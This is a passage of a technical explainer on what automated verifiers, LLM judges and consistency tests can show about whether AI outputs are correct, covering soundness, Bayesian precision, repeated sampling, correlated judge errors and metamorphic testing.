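# What automated verifiers and consistency filters can and cannot show about the truth of AI outputs

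## What it means for an output to pass a check

Automatic checking of AI output means running a second procedure on what an AI system has produced to decide whether to accept it. Developers use it because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, write answers, programs and proofs faster than people can read them, and their mistakes tend to look plausible. The checker may compare a final answer with an answer key, run a program against tests, look for contradictions among several answers, verify a formal proof step by step, or ask another model for a judgement. The verdicts determine which outputs reach a user, how a model scores on a benchmark and, in much of current training, what behaviour earns a reward. In each of these uses, whether passing means that an output is correct depends on the check.

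The *generator* is the model whose outputs are being checked. A *verifier* is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output; a score becomes a verdict once somebody sets a threshold. *Ground truth* is the fact of whether the output is correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which compares 37 language models as problem solvers and as checkers, defines two functions for a problem x and an output y. The verdict, V(x, y), is 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. The ground truth, c(x, y), is 1 if y is in the set of correct outputs for x and 0 if it is not. Some problems, such as certain Sudoku grids, have more than one correct output. A good verifier is one whose V agrees with c, but the person running the verifier usually does not know c.

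A question can have a right answer even when nobody knows it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess positions that no human can evaluate reliably and forecasts of events that have not happened yet, both of which have right answers. Anyone checking an output must first decide what "correct" means. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that a right final answer reached through bad steps is a success if only the answer matters and a failure if the reasoning matters too.

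### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A *necessary condition* for truth is a property that every true output has, while a *sufficient condition* is a property that only true outputs have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example that if Nellie is an elephant, then she has a trunk. An animal without a trunk is therefore not an elephant, but an animal with one might be a tapir. Similarly, if every true output passes a check, then an output that fails is false. Inferring that an output is true because it passes is a fallacy, since false outputs might pass too.

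Suppose, as a small example, that a generator has to compute 23 × 47, which is 1081. A very old test compares remainders after division by 9. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces it to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. Adding a number's digits, and repeating until a single digit is left, gives the remainder (a final 9 counts as 0). So 23 gives 5, and 47 gives 11 and then 2. The product of 5 and 2 is 10, which gives 1, so any correct answer must also give 1.

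| Proposed answer | Digit sums | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1081 | 10, then 1 | accept | correct |
| 1082 | 11, then 2 | reject | wrong |
| 1801 | 10, then 1 | accept | wrong |

The test proves that 1082 is wrong, but for 1801 it shows only that the answer differs from the true product by a multiple of 9. The true product is 1081, so the difference is 720, or 9 × 80. Reordering digits never changes their sum, so the test passes every answer that has the right digits in the wrong order.

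Testing with 7 would catch this mistake, because the true product leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 1801 leaves 2. But 1774 passes the tests for 7, 9 and 11, because it is off by 693, which is 7 × 9 × 11. Each added test reduces the number of wrong answers that pass, and in arithmetic enough tests can rule them all out. The product of two two-digit numbers is below 10,000. If a candidate below 10,000 passes for 9, 10, 11 and 13, its error must be a multiple of 12,870, and the only multiple small enough is zero. Passing each test is necessary for the answer to be correct, and passing all four is sufficient. Few questions outside mathematics allow such an argument, and without it one can keep adding checks and never know which errors remain.

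McConnell and colleagues also describe a version with a random divisor. For factors and answers up to 2³², a verifier that draws a random prime below 2²⁸ accepts any given wrong product with probability at most 1 in 1,024. This bound holds however the generator arrived at the product, as long as it commits to its answer before the verifier draws the prime.

### Certificates

A *certificate* is evidence that a machine can check and that suffices to establish a stated claim. For example, the numbers 23 and 47 certify that 1081 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, because multiplying them gives 1081. This holds whether they came from a careful algorithm or a lucky guess. McConnell and colleagues argue for building software on this principle. Their certifying algorithms return, with each output, a witness that the output is right for the given input, and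 a small separate checker examines the witness. The user has to trust the checker and understand why the witness suffices, but can ignore how the main program works.

A claim can be true even if the verifier rejects the certificate offered for it. Suppose a generator claims that 1081 is composite and offers 21 and 51 as factors. The verifier multiplies them, gets 1071 and rejects the pair, but 1081 is still composite. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual definition from complexity theory to language-model agents. Under that definition, an input x has the property in question exactly when *some* certificate w, of length at most polynomial in the length of x, makes the verifier accept the pair (x, w). Rejecting one w therefore doesn't rule out that the verifier would accept another.

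A certificate also proves nothing beyond its own claim. Substituting 2 into x² = 4 proves that 2 is a solution, but not that it is the only solution (−2 is another). Yin (2026) found this gap in a checker for symbolic mathematics in *Grading the Graders*. Substitution could confirm the roots that a model proposed but could not reveal one that the model had missed.

### Verdict against truth

Many verifiers can neither prove nor disprove that an output is correct, so their error rates matter. A verifier can pass or reject an output, and the output can be correct or incorrect, which gives four cases. The counts below are for an imaginary batch of 100 outputs, 60 of them correct.

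| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | 54 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| **Verifier rejects** | 6 (false negatives) | 30 (true negatives) |

The *true positive rate* is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, 10 of 40, or 25%. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, 54 of 64, or about 84%. The chance that an accepted output is wrong is 10 in 64, or about 16%, which is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. This chance depends on how often the generator is right, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship.

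A verifier's false positive rate depends on which mistakes it is tested on. The remainder test for 9 accepts 999 of the 8,999 wrong four-digit answers to 23 × 47, a rate of 11%, but it accepts every wrong answer that shuffles the digits of the correct one, 1081. A verifier can therefore perform very well on random mistakes and still accept the ones a particular generator tends to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that testers should measure the rate on the generator's own errors.

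A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong output, and *complete* if it never rejects a correct one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The remainder test is complete but not sound. Engineers also treat both properties as matters of degree. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), for example, measures soundness by false positives and completeness by false negatives.

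In complexity theory, an interactive proof has a verifier question a prover over several rounds. It is sound if no prover, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted except with some small probability. Shu and colleagues give the example of a prover who claims that two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) differ in structure. In each round, the verifier secretly picks one graph, relabels its points at random and asks which of the two it was. If the structures differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 23 times in a row is about 1 in 8.4 million. The protocols in their benchmark keep the error at or below that level. A false positive rate measured on a sample of one generator's outputs is only an average, and it gives no such guarantee for a different generator.

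### Two meanings of "sound"

In bug-finding, "sound" often means instead that every violation a tool reports is a real error. Fluri and colleagues use the word this way for their consistency tests, and accept that the tests may miss errors. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) also uses it this way. It presents a logic in which a language model has to prove that a bug it reports is real, and the logic is sound in that it never justifies a false alarm.

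Whether the two meanings of "sound" agree depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the bug report, Mizzle is also sound in the verifier's sense, because it lets no false report through. If the output is the program, the same property is only completeness in the verifier's sense. Mizzle never flags a correct program, but a program it doesn't flag may still have bugs.

Program analysts do not agree on what "sound" and "complete" mean. *Soundness and Completeness*, by Meyer, calls an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University swaps the two definitions. Meyer explains that the terms are relative to a purpose. Suppose an analysis wrongly concludes that some part of a program can never run. In a tool that warns about bad style, this is a false alarm, so the tool is incomplete. In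 a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the same mistake makes the analysis unsound, because the compiler will remove code the program needs. Similarly, the remainder test is sound as a bug-finder, since every product it rejects is wrong, but unsound as a verifier, since it accepts 1801. When a paper describes an AI checker as sound, it is worth checking which kind of error the word is meant to rule out.

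### References, fixed filters and learned verifiers

Most checks compare the output with a *reference*, such as an answer key, a test suite, a source document or a formal statement. Errors in the reference produce wrong verdicts. If an answer key lists 1801 instead of 1081, an exact-match check will reject the correct answer every time. Yin therefore asks who supplied the specification for any checking scheme, and wants a source whose errors are independent of the generator's. Another language model's answer does not qualify because, although it comes from outside, it is prone to the same kinds of mistake. Even with a good reference, a check can fail if the verifier receives the wrong input. One verifier in Yin's case studies passed all 42 of its unit tests but gave no protection in use, because the model under examination had passed it the wrong subproblems.

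A *fixed filter*, such as a string match, a test suite or a proof checker, is a verifier that applies a rule someone wrote in advance rather than one learned from training data. Because the rule can be read, one can ask whether passing is necessary for truth, sufficient, or neither. If the tests are right, a correct program passes all of them, so passing is necessary, but it isn't sufficient because a wrong program may pass too. Matching a correct answer key is sufficient but not necessary, since a plain string comparison rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2". For this reason, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats correctness as relative to a particular version of the verifier, including how it extracts and normalises an answer.

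A *learned verifier* relies on the judgement of a trained model, either a general one prompted to assess a solution or one trained for the purpose. It has no written rule to examine, so the case for trusting it rests on measured error rates. These can be high when the subject is hard for the verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that the accuracy of verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many disciplines. Learned verifiers also tend to err by accepting wrong answers, whereas answer-matching rules tend to err by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. However, another trained model in their survey accepted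 only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Three readings of a pass

"It passed" can mean that the output meets the rule, that it is probably true, or that it is true.

The weakest of these claims is that the output meets the rule, and it is usually safe to accept. The number 1801, for example, does leave remainder 1. But a pass supports this claim only if the verifier examined the actual output, which does not always happen. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* reports 23 false positives in which a language model altered a text while passing it to the checking code, so that the altered version met the instruction although the original did not. When the verifier is learned and has no written rule, a pass shows only that a model returned the verdict "correct".

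Calling the output probably true requires knowing the verifier's precision on this generator's answers to this kind of question. In the imaginary batch of 100, a pass raises the chance that an answer is correct from 60% to 84%. Lu and colleagues derive that precision is also the accuracy of a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Without figures like these, a pass may still be evidence, but its strength is unknown.

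A check shows that an output is true only if passing it is a sufficient condition for the claim at issue. Multiplying the proposed factors of 1081 meets that standard. A proof checker can meet it for a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the original did. John D. Cook's blog post *Automation and Validation* gives an example from collision-avoidance software, which Cook looked into while working for Amazon's drone programme. The software was formally verified, but the guarantee was for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Real aircraft do not fly like that, and Cook remarks that the software would be unnecessary if they did.

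## How much a pass raises the chance that an answer is true

When a verifier passes some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones, a pass is evidence that an answer is correct, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Let p be the share of all the generator's answers that are correct, T the verifier's true positive rate and F its false positive rate. Of all the answers, a share Tp are correct and pass, and a share F(1 − p) are wrong and pass. Precision, the share of passing answers that are correct, is therefore Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)).

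The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a chance of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Among accepted answers, the odds of being correct are Tp to F(1 − p), which splits into two factors:

odds after a pass = p/(1 − p) × T/F

The factor p/(1 − p) is the *prior odds*, the odds before the check. A pass multiplies these odds by T/F, the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 9. If 20% of the generator's answers are correct, a pass raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, a 69% chance that the answer is correct. If only 2% are correct, a pass raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 9 to 49, and an answer that passed is still wrong about 84% of the time. A rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − T)/(1 − F), here one ninth, which lowers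 a 20% chance to about 3%.

Reducing false positives raises precision far more than accepting the last few correct answers does. Raising T from 90% to 100% increases the ratio from 9 to 10, while cutting F from 10% to 1% increases it from 9 to 90. The table applies the rule to this imaginary verifier and to the language-model judge and trained scorer mentioned earlier, using the error rates that Gupta and Joshi cite.

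| Verifier | T | F | T/F | Precision if 50% are correct | If 20% are | If 2% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary verifier | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 69% | 16% |
| Language model as judge | 83.8% | 33.6% | 2.5 | 71% | 38% | 5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scorer | 60.8% | 2.0% | 30 | 97% | 88% | 38% |

A pass from the trained scorer raises the odds that an answer is true about twelve times as much as a pass from the judge, even though the scorer wrongly rejects many true answers. The test may overstate the scorer's accuracy, because the testers made the wrong answers by artificially corrupting text instead of using mistakes from a generator.

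A verifier's error rates also depend on which model generated the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. Because it passed the other 83% of the strong generator's wrong answers, a pass can multiply the odds that an answer from that generator is true by at most 1.2. Most accepted answers may still be correct, but only because the generator is usually right.

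### Sampling until something passes

Many systems draw several answers to the same question and return one that the verifier accepts. If a system keeps drawing until an answer passes, its accuracy equals the verifier's precision. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the average number of draws as 1/(Tp + F(1 − p)). For the imaginary verifier and a generator that is right 20% of the time, the average is just under four.

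In practice there is a limit of N samples. Let a be the chance that a sample is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. Then a = Tp and s = a + F(1 − p). If samples are independent, the i-th is the first to pass, and is also correct, with probability (1 − s)ⁱ⁻¹a. Adding this up over all N samples gives a geometric series, whose sum is the chance S(N) of returning a correct answer:

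S(N) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor is the chance that at least one sample passes, and a/s is the precision. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and S(N) approaches a/s, its ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the formula for a system that picks at random among all the accepted samples. Picking at random gives the same S(N) because independent samples already arrive in random order.

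With T = 90%, F = 10% and 20% of answers correct, a is 0.18 and s is 0.26.

| Samples | Coverage | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 3 | 49% | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 31% | under 0.1% |

Coverage is the chance that at least one sample is correct, and a perfect verifier would return a correct answer at that rate. With ten samples, coverage is 89%, but the actual system returns a correct answer only 66% of the time, and more samples cannot raise that rate above 69%. More sampling mainly makes the system return an answer when it would otherwise return none, and the share of returned answers that are wrong never falls.

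With a single sample, checking lowers the success rate from 20% to 18%, because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer and the system has nothing to replace it with. Iyengar measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for coding agents to fix. When the agent had one attempt, filtering its patches through a language-model verifier cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter lets fewer wrong patches through, so it may still be worth using if a wrong patch is worse than none.

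The ceiling hardly matters when the number of samples (N) is small and the false positive rate (F) is low. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the success rate by at most N × F. With ten samples and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the reduction is at most one percentage point.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the time, on the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also chose final answers by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers). With the method that improved most, the success rate rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model had produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but these methods often failed to select it.

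A stricter verifier can raise the ceiling on accuracy. If the verifier gives scores, raising the threshold for acceptance lowers both T and F. Suppose it lowers the imaginary verifier's T from 90% to 30% and its F from 10% to 1%. The likelihood ratio then rises from 9 to 30 and precision from 69% to 88%, but the average number of draws needed also rises, from about 4 to about 15. The *ROC curve* plots T against F as the threshold changes. Dorner and colleagues show that if T and F shrink to zero together, accuracy approaches the value given by Bayes' rule with T/F replaced by the slope of this curve at its origin. If instead a threshold accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones, accuracy reaches 100%. Drawing N answers and returning the highest-scoring one leads to the same limit as N grows.

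Testing a verifier with a few samples does not reveal the limit its accuracy would reach with many more. With a small budget the threshold has to be lenient, so results depend on the other end of the curve, where the verifier accepts nearly everything. Dorner and colleagues prove that any accuracy observed up to a given budget is consistent both with a verifier whose accuracy later reaches 100% and with one whose accuracy falls to zero. Ruling out oddly shaped curves excludes the fall to zero, but accuracy may still stop improving immediately after that budget. In their experiments on a grade-school mathematics question, different verifiers gave similar gains at first and then diverged.

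### When a wrong answer has a cost

The table above assumes that every question is equally hard, but difficulty varies widely. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If that rate held for every problem, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Answers that pass after many rejections come mostly from hard problems like these, where the prior odds of a correct answer are low.

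Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the consequences for code using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with unit tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and took ground truth from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests and so catch errors that the originals miss. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false positive.

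Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was less accurate on a single attempt. For several models, precision (the share of passing programs that were correct) was below the accuracy of one attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Precision limits the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach, so no amount of sampling could bring these models level with GPT-4o's single attempt. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

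Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and a wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and scored 0 if no program passed. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and averaged the result over 1,000 random orderings. Even when sampling carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often very low. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, it was five or fewer for all four models tested, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The decline was much more gradual for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

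Their mathematical model shows why a pass on a later attempt is weaker evidence that a program is correct. It assumes that tasks are either easy or hard, so each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they estimated that 58% of tasks are easy, that Llama solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13%, and that the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. With these values, one rejection lowers the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third.

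If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. With c = 2 it is 67%, which allows only one attempt. With c = 10 it is 91%, and even an answer that passes on the first attempt isn't likely enough to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues also found that at a ratio of 10, almost all their models were best left unused. Those models are now old, but the reasoning applies to any generator for which some problems are much harder than others.

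For the same reason, a system with many problems to solve should not use all its attempts on one of them. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare two policies. The first works on each problem until an answer passes. The second attempts every problem once, sets aside those that pass, and repeats with the rest. They prove that the second policy solves more problems with the same number of attempts. This holds even with an imperfect verifier, as long as T is greater than F, which is also the condition for a pass to be evidence at all.

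### Stronger generators and fixed thresholds

Iyengar's study introduces SPLIT, a method for dividing a fixed budget between generators, samples and checking. It estimates a, s and the spread of difficulty from a small pilot with known answers, then uses an extended version of the formula for S(N) to choose a plan. On tasks outside the pilot, the plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as "use the strongest model" or "check as much as possible", lost 2.5 points or more in at least one setting.

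The study also revisits Stroebl and colleagues' data. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the false positive rate rose with accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o (rank correlation 0.97). On MBPP+, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models. Iyengar calls this a replication, which is confusing because Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false positives. The two results use different denominators, with Iyengar dividing false positives by all wrong programs and Stroebl and colleagues, in their main comparison, dividing them by all programs that pass.

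A strong model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the tests than a weak model's, while its passing programs are still more likely to be correct, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose that a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. Suppose also that every correct program passes. If each model writes 100 programs, the weak model has 10 correct passes and 1.8 wrong ones, so about 15% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model has 90 correct passes and 3 wrong ones, so about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

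With verifiers that give scores, the rise in false positives depended on the threshold. Iyengar compared two generators on MATH-500 using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed more often than wrong answers from the 8B version under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust. With either kind of verifier, someone who switches to a new generator has to measure the error rates again.

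### Asking again, and asking more judges

When one verdict is weak evidence, collecting several can help. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and make their mistakes independently. A majority of the three then accepts 97.2% of correct answers and 2.8% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 9 to about 35, and precision for a generator that is right 20% of the time rises from 69% to 90%. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which a majority of independent voters, each right more than half the time, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

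The theorem fails when the voters share their mistakes. Iyengar models this by giving each answer a *propensity* q, the chance that any one call to a judge accepts it. An obviously wrong answer has a q near 0, but a persuasive wrong answer has a high q. With enough calls, a majority vote accepts nearly every answer with q above one half and rejects nearly every answer with q below it. If every q is exactly 0 or 1, repeating the call never changes the verdict.

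Tₖ and Fₖ are the rates at which a majority of k calls accepts correct and wrong answers, respectively. Precision depends on the ratio of these rates, so, by Iyengar's second proposition, k calls lower the precision ceiling compared with one call exactly when Fₖ/F₁ is greater than Tₖ/T₁. This means that voting multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

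In an example from the proof, 40% of a generator's answers are correct. Every judge accepts the same 90% of the correct answers and rejects the rest, so voting leaves T, the share of correct answers accepted, at 90%. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a q, or chance of being accepted in a single call, of 0.75, and 40% have a q of 0.05. A single call accepts 47% of the wrong answers, but a large vote accepts 60%, because it accepts all those with a q of 0.75. The precision ceiling therefore falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct answer has a q of 0.6, a large vote raises T from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though more wrong answers are accepted.

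Iyengar tested the condition on stored verdicts from eight language-model judges, treating each call as a random draw from the eight. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The first increase is proportionally larger, so the likelihood ratio fell slightly, from about 1.84 to 1.79. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though its average hardly moved, and the final success rate changed by less than half a point. The extra calls were mostly a waste of money because the judges shared too many mistakes for voting to help. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

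On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by contrast, nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct ones by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%, and with 64 samples the success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. The effect of more votes therefore has to be measured for each kind of question.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges overlap. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

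k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2, and an unlimited number of similar ones would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity left an error rate of about 9% where independence would have left about 0.02%.

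Some of this could be due to ambiguous sentences, where the models share a defensible reading that most annotators didn't choose. But the result was similar on RewardBench, where each item has a fixed correct answer. There, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes, and the panel scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%. Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem either, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

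Even a different type of judge may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares prompted language models with vendors' "decision models" and finds that errors are also correlated across the two types. Its data cannot separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters.

Judges can also share mistakes with the generator. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge that compares answers with its own will accept a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. As a result, it overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer. It underestimates the accuracy of stronger models by marking correct answers wrong. The paper therefore recommends measuring error rates separately for each pairing of judge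 and generator.

### Combining weak verifiers

Correlated errors limit what a panel of verifiers can add, but they don't make it useless. If the verdicts are independent given whether the answer is true, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by each verdict's likelihood ratio, which gives better verifiers more weight. Suppose one verifier accepts 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones, while two poor verifiers each accept 60% of true answers and 50% of false ones. If the first rejects an answer and the other two accept it, a majority vote would accept it. But the rejection multiplies the odds that the answer is true by 1/9 and each acceptance by only 1.2, so together they cut the odds to about a sixth of what they were.

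*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system built on this principle from 33 judges and reward models of moderate size. Weights learned from plentiful labelled answers picked correct responses up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average of the scores. Such labels are usually scarce, so Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly without them. If two verifiers are independent given whether an answer is correct, how often they agree depends only on their error rates and the share of answers that are correct. Weaver estimates that share from a labelled sample of about 1% of the data, then finds the error rates that best fit the observed agreement across all pairs. With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same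 as o3-mini, a stronger model of the period.

When the independence assumption is wrong, the calculation produces too much confidence. Two identical copies of a judge with a ratio of 9 would appear to multiply the odds by 81. For a generator that is right 20% of the time, the calculation would give a 95% chance that the answer is correct, when the true figure is 69%, the same as with one copy. Some of this error is tolerable in a system that only ranks answers, because the best answer has to come first but its probability doesn't have to be accurate.

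Kohli found that weighting helped much less. Standard methods for weighting the nine judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with access to the correct labels. One likely reason is that Kohli's judges were about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36% on the main dataset, whereas Weaver's verifiers varied widely, so discounting the bad ones could help more. Gupta and Joshi list the question as unresolved, citing another method, which accounts for correlation between judges and beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

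A panel can also be useful when its judges are equivalent to only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, used 21 judge configurations and estimated that they were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single member. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

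When Iyengar tested Weaver's combined scores, they beat simpler judging on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. Choosing the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

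## Consistency tests and what a violation proves

A consistency test compares a generator's answers with one another, so it doesn't need the known answers required to measure a verifier's error rates. Fluri and colleagues define the method in general terms. A *consistency rule* links a relation P between questions to a relation Q between answers, so that whenever P holds among some questions, Q must hold among their true answers. The tester picks questions that satisfy P, collects the generator's answers and looks for cases where Q fails.

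Their example, from 2023, concerns forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup. A team cannot win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so surviving is at least as likely as winning. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning, it should therefore give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Suppose it gives 40%. If both forecasts were right, the second would be at least as high as the first, so at least one of them is wrong. The test does not show which. The 50% may be too high, the 40% may be too low, or both forecasts may be off. (A forecast is "wrong" here if it differs from the probability that a correct model of the world would give.)

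The size of a contradiction sets a minimum for the total error. If two forecasts contradict each other by ten percentage points, their errors must add up to at least ten points, so at least one forecast is off by five points or more.

A rule can also specify how two decisions should compare, even when people dispute which decision is right. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with better and worse criminal records. A worse record should not help a suspect get bail, even if people disagree about who deserves it. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail for the original record but changed its decision for a worse one.

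The answers in a set can all be true only if they are consistent, but consistent answers can still be false. A violation of the rule proves an error only if the questions satisfy P and the rule follows from P. Logic guarantees both in the World Cup example, but either can fail when a program rewrites the questions.

### Metamorphic testing

Software testers have long used the same reasoning, which they call *metamorphic testing*. They often lack a *test oracle*, a mechanism that decides whether a program's output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way around this in a 1998 report, now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). Their method uses each test that a program seems to have passed to create new tests for errors the first one may have missed. For example, a program that squares numbers should return the same result for 12.7 and −12.7. If the results differ, the tester knows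 the program has a fault, even without knowing what 12.7² is. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a relation as a necessary condition for the program to be correct.

Paraphrasing a sentence, unlike changing the sign of a number, is inexact. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how much this matters. They collected 191 relations from earlier research, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer", and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. In about 561,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%.

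Because the original questions came from labelled datasets, Cho and colleagues could also check whether the answer to each original question was correct. The table gives approximate shares of all tests, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation held** | 53% | 27% |
| **Relation violated** | 11% | 10% |

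When the original answer was wrong, the test produced a contradiction only about a quarter of the time (10 of 37). More often, the model made a similar mistake on the altered question, and the two wrong answers agreed. In the table, the original answer was correct in about half of the violations, so a violation is little help in identifying which answer is wrong.

In some of those cases the second answer was wrong, and in others neither answer was wrong. Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad alteration. For instance, a relation that adds a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which need not have the same answer. Other false alarms arose because a question had several right answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles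 I, so a model that gives one answer and then the other has made no mistake.

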